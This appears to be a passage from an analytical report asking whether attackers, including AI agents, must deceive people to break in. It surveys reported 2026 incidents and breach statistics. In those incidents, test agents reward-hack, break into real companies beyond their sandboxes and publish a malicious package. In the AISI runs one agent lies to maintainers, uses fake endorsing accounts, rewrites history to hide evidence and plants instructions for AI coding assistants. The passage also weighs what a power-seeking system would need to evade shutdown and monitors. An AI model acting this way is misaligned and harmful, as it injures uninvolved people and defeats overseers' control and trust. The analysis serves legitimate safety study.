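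The agents had learned some of this behaviour in training. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend.

Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. (OpenAI says the model was not meant for public release, though The Hacker News writes that it was.) GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. OpenAI ran both without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

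In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The company measured this itself, and a large reduction does not mean the tendency disappeared. But the result suggests that the incident is a poor guide to how often a released product would attack infrastructure, and a better guide to what similar models could do for someone who had removed the safeguards.

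### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. According to Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), this happened in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

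Claude's task in the tests was to find a piece of secret data on a simulated network. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but Irregular, an outside testing company, had left a connection open by mistake. In these cases the models had received false information, but the people whose systems they entered had not.

The first case involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the model failed to reach the simulated target in four runs, found the real company online and got in through weak passwords and services that required no login. It took credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of real data. It carried on even after deciding the company was probably real. Carelessness made the break-in possible, since somebody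 had chosen the weak passwords and left the services open.

In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 read a fictional document telling new employees to install a certain software package. No such package existed, so Claude created a malicious one with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It expected the fictional company's systems to download the package automatically. Instead, 15 real systems installed and ran it in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs new packages to check them for malicious code. Claude collected the scanner's credentials and used them to get further into that company's systems.

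The entry into the security company belongs in the class where no person acts, because an automated scanner installed the package. The other 14 systems are harder to classify because Help Net Security doesn't report whether people or programs installed the package on them, or whether anyone there mistook it for something else. If a developer installed it believing it was a genuine tool, that case would resemble the poisoned updates discussed earlier, but the argument for deception would be stronger because Claude had invented the whole package.

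Claude needed an email address to register with PyPI and publish the package, but the first email providers it tried required a phone number. It failed to get a number from a free service, tried to pay for one, and eventually found a provider that didn't require one. These obstacles were in automated sign-up systems, and Help Net Security doesn't describe Claude having to convince anyone.

The third case involved an unreleased research model. After failing to reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 systems on the internet and broke into one company's internet-facing application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise. Hamit lists methods used across the three incidents, including exploiting weak passwords and services without a login, and inserting database commands into an input field. These all act on software. Hamit does not say which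 one worked in this case. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the methods as "basic techniques".

Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents seems to have changed. In July it called them closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. By September it blamed the malicious package on biased reasoning and recklessness, according to *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026). The later explanation puts more of the fault on the model, but Anthropic did not attribute the attack to a wish for power in either one.

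### Medicare, WorkOS and other poorly documented cases

AI agents have also entered a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, mentions this alongside two other incidents during training or testing, in which agents accessed a research organisation's private data and altered another party's database. Carlson's summary does not explain how the agents got into any of these systems, so putting the incidents in any of the four classes would be a guess. For the same reason, they are not evidence for or against the claim that deception comes first.

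In October 2026, an AI hacking tool called ARTEX broke into WorkOS, an American technology company. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that a security researcher was testing the tool when it began acting outside its test environment. WorkOS had left an old internal application exposed to the internet, and the application accepted an easily guessed identifier. ARTEX logged in with this identifier and copied customers' names, contact details and business correspondence.

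The first confirmed access was on 25 October, and an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system five days later. The researcher came forward and said that it had been an accident and that he had deleted the data. WorkOS and an outside investigator checked his technical evidence and confirmed that his tool had carried out the attack, but they could not establish his intent from this evidence alone. The tool got in through an exposed service with a weak login, so the case belongs with the break-ins that exploited carelessness.

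### Attacks with a human operator

In November 2025, before any of these incidents, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including looking for flaws, writing exploits and harvesting credentials. Human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack.

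The operators lied to Claude, telling it that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. The lie got them past the model's safeguards, but it did not get them into a victim's network or deceive any person. Anthropic named no victims, so outsiders cannot check how each break-in began. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes overstated its results or made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. The agents at Hugging Face eight months later had no operator to correct such mistakes, but they still got well beyond initial access.

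Criminals have since taken up ARTEX, the tool from the WorkOS case. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* describes an FBI warning of 13 November 2026 that attackers had been using it since at least August. The FBI said they had sometimes gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Press reports also link ARTEX to a break-in at an unclassified system used by the CIA, but how the attackers got in is unclear.

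Other reports leave out the detail that matters for this question:

- The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis said that an outside attacker had used "offensive agentic techniques" to enter its internal systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident* quotes the company referring to "exploited vulnerabilities", which points to technical access, but gives no account of the first step.
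- In a case before Spain's data protection regulator, an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data, according to Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*. Whether this entry was deceptive depends on where the login came from.
- An autonomous agent tried to get cloud credentials from the AI company Perplexity, which blocked it. Related attacks did obtain such credentials at two other companies, as The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports.

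People were behind at least some of these attacks, so the attacks are weaker evidence of what an AI system would do by itself. They still suggest that the abilities shown at Hugging Face are not limited to one company's research model.

### What an accident can show about a system that seeks power

FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS showed that human attackers can break into a device without deceiving anyone. Extending that lesson to AI systems requires much less of an assumption after the Hugging Face intrusion, in which AI agents found new flaws, used them to enter a real company and spread through its systems, without a person choosing the target or directing each step. The agents' motive does not affect this part of the argument, because an exploit that can steal test answers can also steal other things.

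Schneier asked how the incident differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". He was asking about legal responsibility, but the two also differ technically. A worm repeats the attack its author gave it, so it fails against machines without the flaw that attack exploits. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring*, points out that these agents made decisions as they went along and looked for another way in when one failed. Patching a single flaw would therefore have been less likely to stop them than to stop WannaCry.

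The agents also gained much more access than they seem to have needed. Their goal was to get the solutions to a test, but they collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform. Writers on AI risk have long argued that a system with almost any goal may seek access and resources because these are useful for many purposes. The intrusion fits that argument, although it does not show that the agents sought access for its own sake or would have tried to keep it once they had the solutions.

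In other ways, the agents had it easier than a system seeking power would. OpenAI had given them computers to run on, set them a hacking task and switched off safeguards. But OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model. A system seeking lasting power would have to prevent this or survive it, perhaps by running on machines its developer did not control. It would also need to leave fewer traces than these agents, which left thousands of failed attempts in their victim's logs. However, developers routinely run this sort of test to find out what their models can do, so a system with worse aims might one day have similarly favourable conditions.

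The accidents also do not show that such a system would choose to avoid deception. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing the models' ability to break into computers, and a simulated network has few people to deceive. In other tests, by the UK AI Security Institute, AI agents have used false identities. An agent that can both exploit software and deceive people could use whichever was easier against a particular target.

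## Two tests of AI agents by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, has AI agents attack simulated company networks. In one simulation, The Last Ones, agents took over a whole network that had nobody in it to deceive, a result that bears on whether an AI system needs to deceive anyone. A separate set of runs in July 2026 is relevant to whether an AI system will try. Agents in those runs had access to the live internet, and one invented false identities to get malicious code past a real software developer.

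### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. The agent's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reused AISI's data, describes the task as exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs function. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and the agent has a standard set of hacking tools. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

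In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

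The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of progress, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But other evidence also suggests that the newer version was better. It finished Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the earlier version got stuck in the office part of that network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also rates the newer version well above GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, and the earlier one about equal to it.

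No post title on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 mentions a newer result on The Last Ones, so the May figures may understate what current models can do. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete, measured by how long an expert would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

### A network with nobody in it

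AISI mentions no simulated employees in its descriptions of The Last Ones, and all the steps it lists target machines. An agent could not have sent a phishing email or phoned a help desk, because nobody was there to respond. Mythos Preview therefore finished without deceiving anyone, but not because it chose to be honest.

AISI also designed the network so that an attacker could take it over by technical means. If the last password had existed only in an employee's head, every agent would have failed without talking to that employee, and we would have learned just as little about real companies. The result does show that a model can find and follow a long technical route where one exists. Evidence that such routes exist in real networks has to come from real intrusions, such as Volt Typhoon's.

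The range also leaves out the first step of an attack, since AISI describes its ranges as small, undefended company networks "where initial access has already been gained". The results therefore bear on the weaker claim that an attacker will have to deceive someone at some point after getting in, but they do not test the strict claim that deception comes first. In this one small network, an agent went from a foothold to the protected data without anyone's help.

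A real company might have made that harder. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and agents aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders.

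The range has no defenders, which removes one of the main reasons to deceive anyone halfway through an attack. On a defended network, an intruder may have to mislead an employee who investigates an alarm, for instance by making its activity look like an administrator's. The Hugging Face intrusion provides some of the missing evidence, since those agents broke into a real company that was monitoring its systems.

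Other limits on the test probably made the agents look weaker. Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. With only ten attempts, the measured success rate could also be too high or too low. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. That range is much too wide to predict how often such attacks would work, although a single success shows that a model can complete one.

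### The July runs with live internet access

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, one existing and one new, in 122 runs. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were instructed to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits.

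AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also turned off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking activity to measure the models' full abilities. Nobody told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, or to avoid social engineering.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run.

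The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that 17 and 2 are counts, not rates. AISI gives the number of runs for each of these models, so we can calculate rough rates. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, or 3%. The other five models took none in 44 runs between them. But AISI has not shown that it tested the models under matching conditions, so even these rates are not a fair comparison.

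The runs were also not independent of each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. (RAND's researchers also saw one AI model build on the progress of another.) So some of the 10 runs might have gone as intended if an earlier one had not gone wrong.

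GPT-5.6 Sol probed and signed up for outside services, and it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, though this did not work. As OpenAI describes them, neither action involved deceiving anyone. Mythos 5 was the model that tried to deceive people.

### The maintainer who refused the code

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 searched the internet for anything connected to its exercise and mistakenly treated a real open-source project as related because its name matched one of the exercise's keywords. Neither the project nor its maintainers had any connection to AISI. The agent decided to add malicious code to the project, expecting an automatic update to install the code on a machine inside the simulated network. The Hacker News calls this reasoning "wrong at every link".

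The plan was a supply-chain compromise, like NotPetya and the attack on Axios. It depended on a person, because a maintainer had to accept the agent's pull request into the project. The agent combined the malicious code with a real bug fix. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence.

The agent then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical paper. The agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own denial so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It also wrote to both maintainers under invented identities. The maintainer closed the pull request anyway.

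The agent did briefly gain access to an isolated environment in which a member of the public ran the code to see what it did. This person suspected that the code was malicious and so was not deceived. The agent had also hidden instructions in its messages to get AI coding assistants to run the code, a tactic that would have misled only software.

AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm. It added that the margin was narrow in several cases, because people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, stopped the agents. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), a summary on Schneier's blog, reports that Mythos 5 did not solve the challenge in any run with unsanctioned behaviour. The agent's lies therefore did not get it a solution. One failed campaign is weak evidence of how persuasive AI systems are, and controlled experiments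 can measure this better.

### Whether the agent knew the people were real

AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the agents' persistence in looking for other ways through a hard challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led them to believe, wrongly, that they could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. In other runs, agents went beyond the task even though they had everything they needed to solve it as intended. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the goal.

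AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If it thought the maintainers were characters in the exercise, its lies were more like bluffing in a game. Those lies could still have deceived the maintainers, who were not part of the exercise, but they would be weaker evidence that the model is willing to deceive people it knows are real.

AISI investigated this in a follow-up published on 23 October. It gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of the agent's work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 attacked just as often when AISI repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no link to the test. Mythos 5 would agree that the attack was harmful and then carry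 it out. In its reasoning, it often concluded that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one.

These findings make an innocent misunderstanding less likely but do not rule it out, because a model with good reason to think it is in a test may not believe a sentence to the contrary. AISI warned that its analysis covered only cybersecurity tests, and that a model's written reasoning cannot fully explain what drove its actions.

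*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the incident from partway through the transcript and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. Three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. The original decision was therefore not a fluke. However, the replays started after the run had already gone wrong, so 83% is not the chance that Mythos 5 would attack someone in a new run. Most of its 43 runs in July involved no unsanctioned action. The gap between models suggests that a tendency to attack in this way is not a fixed feature of AI systems. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

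### Needing to deceive and choosing to

The universal claim is about what an attacker needs. An agent lied to real people in the July runs, but this does not support the claim, because the agent had no need to lie. AISI says that a solution within the intended task existed even in the runs with faulty instructions, and nothing in its account suggests that this solution involved deceiving anyone. The agent needed a person's approval only because it had chosen to attack a project with a human reviewer. Even frequent deception would show only that AI agents tend to deceive people, and they might still have been able to succeed without it.

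The disabled safeguards affect the two tests differently. An AI system attempting a takeover would be acting against its developer's wishes and might have escaped or removed any filters. It therefore makes sense to test models without filters when asking whether such a system would need to deceive people. The more serious doubts about The Last Ones concern its realism, since the agents started inside the network and nobody was defending it.

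The test conditions matter more for the July runs. The public cannot use these models in the configuration AISI tested, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Turning off the filters removed an obstacle but did not instruct the model to lie, so it explains how the agent could continue for more than a day better than it explains why the agent turned to deception. The instruction to act as an attacker, with no rule against social engineering, probably had more influence on that turn. A model doing ordinary office work would not be told to act as an attacker.

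It is also unclear how well other safeguards would have worked. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But it acknowledged that one of its AI-based monitors would probably have missed it, because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look justified.

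## How often intrusions begin without deception

Testing the weaker claim, that persuasion usually comes first, requires counts of many intrusions. Most of the counts people quote come from the annual reports of Mandiant and the telecommunications company Verizon. In both, attackers most often got in by exploiting a flaw, which they did in just under a third of cases. About a fifth of cases clearly began with a lie. Roughly half fit neither description, so whether persuasion usually comes first depends largely on how those intrusions began.

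### What the two reports count

Mandiant describes its 2025 sample as more than 500,000 hours of work and doesn't give the number of cases. Its percentages for each industry fit a total of 412 investigations, and the regional figures add up to almost the same number. The breakdown below covers only the cases in which investigators could identify the first step.

| How the attacker got in | Share | Did the attacker deceive anyone? |
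|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a catalogued software flaw | 32% | No, with few exceptions |
| Voice phishing (a deceptive phone call) | 11% | Yes |
| Prior compromise (another group had already broken in) | 10% | Depends on the first group |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | Depends on how they were stolen |
| Web compromise (malicious adverts, rigged search results, infected websites) | 8% | Depends on whether the page lured the visitor |
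| Email phishing | 6% | Yes |
| Insiders | 6% | Mostly |
| Third parties, such as a software supplier | 5% | Depends on how the attacker entered the third party |
| Other | 13% | Mixed |

Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, using records from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. It counts an incident as a breach only if somebody confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, so it excludes attacks that only knock a website offline. Its figures on initial access also exclude breaches that began with an employee's error or abuse of access. Of the remaining 20,000 or so, 31% began with an exploited vulnerability, 16% with phishing, 13% with credential abuse and 6% with pretexting.

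Verizon and Mandiant define phishing differently. Verizon uses the word for a message that the victim acts on later, and uses "pretexting" when the attacker talks or writes back and forth with the victim. A deceptive call to a help desk is therefore pretexting for Verizon and voice phishing for Mandiant, and both count as deception here.

Exploits are the most common way in across all four of Verizon's world regions and each of the six industries its summary covers in detail, though sometimes by a small margin. In retail, they account for 42% of breaches and phishing for 9%. In finance and insurance, the figures are 22% and 20%, and deception might be ahead if the industry tables included pretexting.

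### The widest and narrowest readings

If we count only the clear cases, Mandiant's figures give 32% technical entry and 17% deception, which leaves 51% that could fall either way.

Doing the same for Verizon requires that each breach appear in only one category. This seems to be so. Verizon says that it goes by the first action it can determine, and when it added pretexting to the list, the share for credential abuse fell from 16% to 13%. The addition would not have lowered that share if a breach could sit in both. Orlando (2026), in *What the Verizon DBIR tells us about how breaches happen in 2026*, likewise adds the four categories together and gets 66%, so a third of the breaches began in some way that the headline figures omit. (Orlando works for Push Security, which sells protection against attacks through web browsers.)

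| Sample | Clearly technical | Clearly deceptive | Undetermined | Possible range for technical entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, all cases | 32% | 17% | 51% | 32–83% |
| Verizon | 31% | 22% | 47% | 31–78% |
| Mandiant, ransomware | 47% | 0% | 53% | 47–100% |
| Mandiant, cloud systems | 6% | 38% | 56% | 6–62% |

Even cases that seem clear can be hard to classify. The link sent to Ahmed Mansoor combined a lure with an exploit, and an analyst could reasonably classify such an attack as either. But the flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often were in internet-facing servers, where no lure is needed.

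The range for Mandiant's full sample is too wide to be much use, but the company's details about the undetermined cases narrow it. Most of the insiders were North Korean IT workers hired under false or stolen identities, and others were employees or contractors who had taken bribes. The IT workers got access by deceiving their employers, so at least half of the 6% belongs with deception. Attackers used brute force, trying password after password, to get in in 20% of ransomware cases. Ransomware made up 13% of all investigations, so brute force probably accounts for at least two percentage points of the "other" category. Reclassifying these cases brings the totals to about 34% technical and 20% deceptive.

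Web compromise and prior compromise make up another 18%. Nearly all the examples Mandiant describes involve a lure, such as a doctored copy of a well-known program, or a web page with instructions for visitors to paste a command into their computer to fix a nonexistent problem (a trick known as ClickFix). When one group handed its access to a ransomware crew, the first group had most often got in through a web compromise. If all 18% began with a lure, deception would account for about 38% of cases and technical entry for 34%, with 28% still unknown.

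That assumption is extreme, since some infected websites exploit a flaw in the visitor's browser without prompting the visitor to do anything. Still, exploits lead the headline figures partly because Mandiant puts them in one large category and splits deception across five or six smaller ones.

### Where stolen credentials come from

Verizon's figures depend more on how attackers obtained the credentials in its credential-abuse category. If none came from a deceived person, 44% of breaches began without deception and 22% with it. If all of them did, the figures are 31% and 35%. Breaches that began without deception therefore make up between 47% and 67% of those that Verizon assigns to one of its four categories.

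Mandiant lists the usual sources of stolen credentials. Some come from databases or code repositories exposed by mistake, like the credentials that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset. Others come from criminal forums and old leaks. SpyCloud reports in *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) that criminals circulated 5.3 billion pairs of usernames and passwords last year, and that four in ten corporate users had reused an exposed password. Someone who reuses a password can lose it when an intruder breaks into an unrelated website, without being deceived. SpyCloud sells a service that searches for such leaks, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

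The other main source is infostealers, programs that copy the passwords saved on an infected computer. Mandiant describes criminal groups spreading them through phishing, malicious adverts and infected websites, so many of these thefts probably started with a deception. The person deceived may have been an employee using a home computer, months before anyone used the password and with no connection to the eventual attacker.

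Orlando reports Verizon's finding that half of ransomware victims had a credential leak or an infostealer infection in the 95 days before the attack, and says this draws "a causal line" from credential theft to ransomware. (He later calls the 95 days a median, which would mean the half counts only victims that had such an event.) The evidence is weaker than that, because with billions of passwords in circulation, a large company might have a leak in almost any three-month period, whether or not an attacker used it.

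Better evidence comes from the three percentage points that moved out of credential abuse when Verizon added pretexting as a category. Nearly a fifth of what would have been counted as credential abuse was deception, and pretexting is only one kind of deception. The true share must be higher than a fifth, but it is very unlikely to be all of credential abuse, because attackers can also get in through exposed databases and reused passwords without deceiving anyone.

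### What the "human element" includes

The human element that Verizon finds in 62% of breaches covers any unintentional human contribution at any point. A chart from the previous year's edition, reproduced by DomainTools, lists its components as credential abuse (32%), social actions such as phishing (23%), errors (14%), and interaction with malicious software, such as opening an infected file (7%).

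These components add up to 76%, more than that year's total of about 60%, because one breach can include several of them. Only the second consists of deception. The largest, credential abuse, includes passwords taken from either a phishing page or a leaked database, and errors include mistakes that involve no attacker, such as sending an email to the wrong address.

So the 62% and the 31% for exploits can both be true. The 62% is a share of a total that includes breaches caused by error, which the 31% leaves out. The figures also measure different stages of an attack. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a firewall, finds an administrator's password on it and logs in elsewhere would count toward both. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, three times its share as a first step.

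The total may not be comparable from year to year, either. SANS Institute's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives the figure in the 2024 edition of Verizon's report as 68%. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) quotes Verizon as saying that the 2025 figure, about 60%, was roughly the same as the year before, which suggests that the counting method changed.

The term "identity" causes similar confusion. Palo Alto Networks says that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of the investigations by Unit 42, its response team. That figure covers the whole intrusion, so it would include credentials stolen after entry, as in NotPetya. Sophos (2026) found that identity-related causes dominated initial access in its own cases, but it counts brute force among these causes, along with phishing. An attacker who guesses a password exploits a weakness in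 how a system identifies its users but doesn't deceive any of them, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict Mandiant's.

### Cloud systems, where deception leads

The order reverses when attackers go after data and accounts that an organisation keeps with a cloud provider. Mandiant traced 23% of these cases to voice phishing, 17% to third-party compromise, 16% to stolen credentials, 15% to email phishing, 14% to insiders and only 6% to exploits. The clearly deceptive methods, voice and email phishing, were together more than six times as common as exploits, the only clearly technical one.

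Mandiant doesn't explain the difference, but the likely reason is that cloud customers don't run the software themselves. The provider patches it for everyone, often before customers hear of a flaw. Each customer does control who may log in, so an attacker who wants a particular customer's data has good reason to target those people.

Two groups behind many of the 2025 cases deceived people by telephone. One posed as employees and asked help desks to reset passwords and change the settings for multi-factor authentication, the second check that many systems require after a password. The other talked employees into approving an application that looked like a legitimate business tool but that the attackers controlled. This approval allowed the application to copy the company's data.

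Attackers also reach the cloud by technical means. Mandiant describes a Chinese espionage group that broke into network appliances, probably captured valid credentials there, and used them to reach the machines that run an organisation's virtual servers. It copied some of those servers, including ones that held passwords, and read the copies without switching them on, which kept security software from detecting the activity. From there it reached the cloud mailboxes of developers and administrators. In Mandiant's account, the group did not have to deceive any employee. Still, the figures suggest that deception is the usual way into a target that exists only in the cloud.

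Ransomware attacks tend to rely less on deception. Attackers got in through exploits or brute force in 47% of cases, and neither kind of phishing is listed separately. However, the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 30 cases, and nearly a third began with access from another group, which may well have used deception to get in.

### The trend since 2022

Exploits have topped Mandiant's list of how intrusions begin for six years running. Email phishing fell from 22% of cases in 2022 to 17%, 14% and then 6% in 2025. But voice phishing rose to 11% over the same period, so deception isn't necessarily dying out. Together the two made up 17% of cases in 2025, as much as email phishing alone had in 2023. Attackers seem to have moved from email to the phone, perhaps because software can filter emails more easily than it can interrupt a call.

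In Verizon's figures, the change is on the technical side. The *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* said exploitation had almost tripled in a year and linked the increase to the thefts from MOVEit and similar products. Orlando puts exploitation's share at 15% in that edition, so it must have been about 5% the year before. The share then rose to 20% and later to 31%.

Verizon writes on its web page for the 2026 report that hackers are "shifting their focus from tricking people to exploiting systems". The report's figures support the claim that hackers are exploiting systems more, but not that they are tricking people less. Phishing stayed at 16% and pretexting stayed level within the margin of error. Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, but three of those nine points are the result of making pretexting a new category. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) describes pretexting as having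 been separated from credential misuse, but this accounts for only half of pretexting's 6%. The other half must have come from breaches that the earlier method placed in other categories.

### Missing records and selected cases

Both reports depend on what investigators could reconstruct. In Mandiant's stolen credentials category, the earliest evidence is typically of an attacker logging in with a valid password. The earlier steps left no trace, or nobody kept the records. The attacker could have obtained the password by deceiving someone over the phone or by exploiting a firewall that passwords pass through.

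Some deceptions are especially hard to detect afterwards. Orlando notes that ClickFix made up 2.7% of the attacks that Verizon's contributors detected in browsers, but Microsoft called it the most common way in, at 47% of the attacks it observed. He suspects that investigators who find a malicious program but have no record of the web page that preceded it log the attack as "malware download". If so, Verizon's figures understate deception. Push Security's products record browser activity, so Orlando has a reason to favour this explanation, but it is plausible.

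The minimum share for technical entry is more certain. Mandiant recorded the exploitation of an internet-facing program in 27.7% of all its investigations, including those where it could not identify the first step. Intruders sometimes use this technique once inside, but they mainly use it to get in. So even if every unexplained case began with deception, technical entry would probably not account for much less than a quarter of all investigations.

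The choice of cases also affects the figures. Companies hire Mandiant when an intrusion looks serious, so its sample leaves out small incidents that companies clean up themselves. Verizon's dataset included nearly twice as many breaches in 2026, partly because Verizon collected records in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns that had become public. When thieves use one flaw against hundreds of organisations, as Cl0p's users have done more than once, each victim counts as a separate breach. The Oracle thefts fell within the period, and some of the rise from 20% to 31% may be due to better collection of such cases.

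Deception can also reach many organisations at once. Orlando mentions a phishing campaign against customers of the software company Salesforce that reached more than 1,000, and says it is unclear which of Verizon's categories, if any, would cover it.

Mandiant's regional figures are noisy because the samples are small. In Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, the share of its cases that began with an exploit fell from 64% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. Judging by the percentages in its regional tables, those shares seem to come from only 43 investigations in 2024 and 51 in 2025. Attackers there may have changed their methods, but a few campaigns more or less could also produce much of the drop.

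### The claim that 91% of attacks start with phishing

CISA's claim that more than 90% of successful attacks start with a phishing email often appears elsewhere as 91%. That figure seems to go back to 2012, when the security firm Trend Micro reported that 91% of the targeted attacks in its data involved spear-phishing, phishing written for a particular victim. Targeted attacks are a narrow class, mostly espionage against chosen organisations. They exclude worms and attacks by criminals who scan the internet for any vulnerable server. By 2016 PhishMe, which sold anti-phishing training, was applying the figure to cyberattacks in general, and people have repeated it in that form since.

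It may have been accurate for what Trend Micro measured, but both datasets contradict it as a description of successful attacks today. Even if every undetermined case had begun with some kind of deception, deception would account for 68% of cases in Mandiant's sample and 69% in Verizon's. Email phishing alone could account for even less.

Surveys also lead people to think of phishing as the normal start of an attack. In the British government's 2025 survey of cyber security breaches, 85% of the businesses that had noticed a breach or attack in the past year reported phishing. But the survey counts failed attacks, so the 85% includes businesses that received a fake invoice and deleted it.

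Counting attempts makes phishing look more dominant for two reasons. The first is that phishing emails cost little to send and most of them fail. Orlando gives a median click rate of 1.4% for simulated phishing emails, and not every click lets an attacker in. The second is that employees see the emails, whereas hardly anybody sees a probe against a server. Verizon examined 991 flaws from CISA's catalogue for which a research partner had detected attacks in the past year. Nearly half of them came under attack on 96% of days on average. The survey results might be quite different if company managers could see those attempts as easily as they see phishing emails.

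### The route attackers chose and the routes they had

The main limit of all these figures is that they record only the route an attacker chose. Suppose a hundred companies each have an unpatched server and an employee who would believe a false phone call. If attackers exploit the server at sixty of them and make the call at forty, the statistics will show 60% technical entry and 40% deception. Training every employee perfectly or patching every server would still leave all hundred companies vulnerable, because attackers could use the other route.

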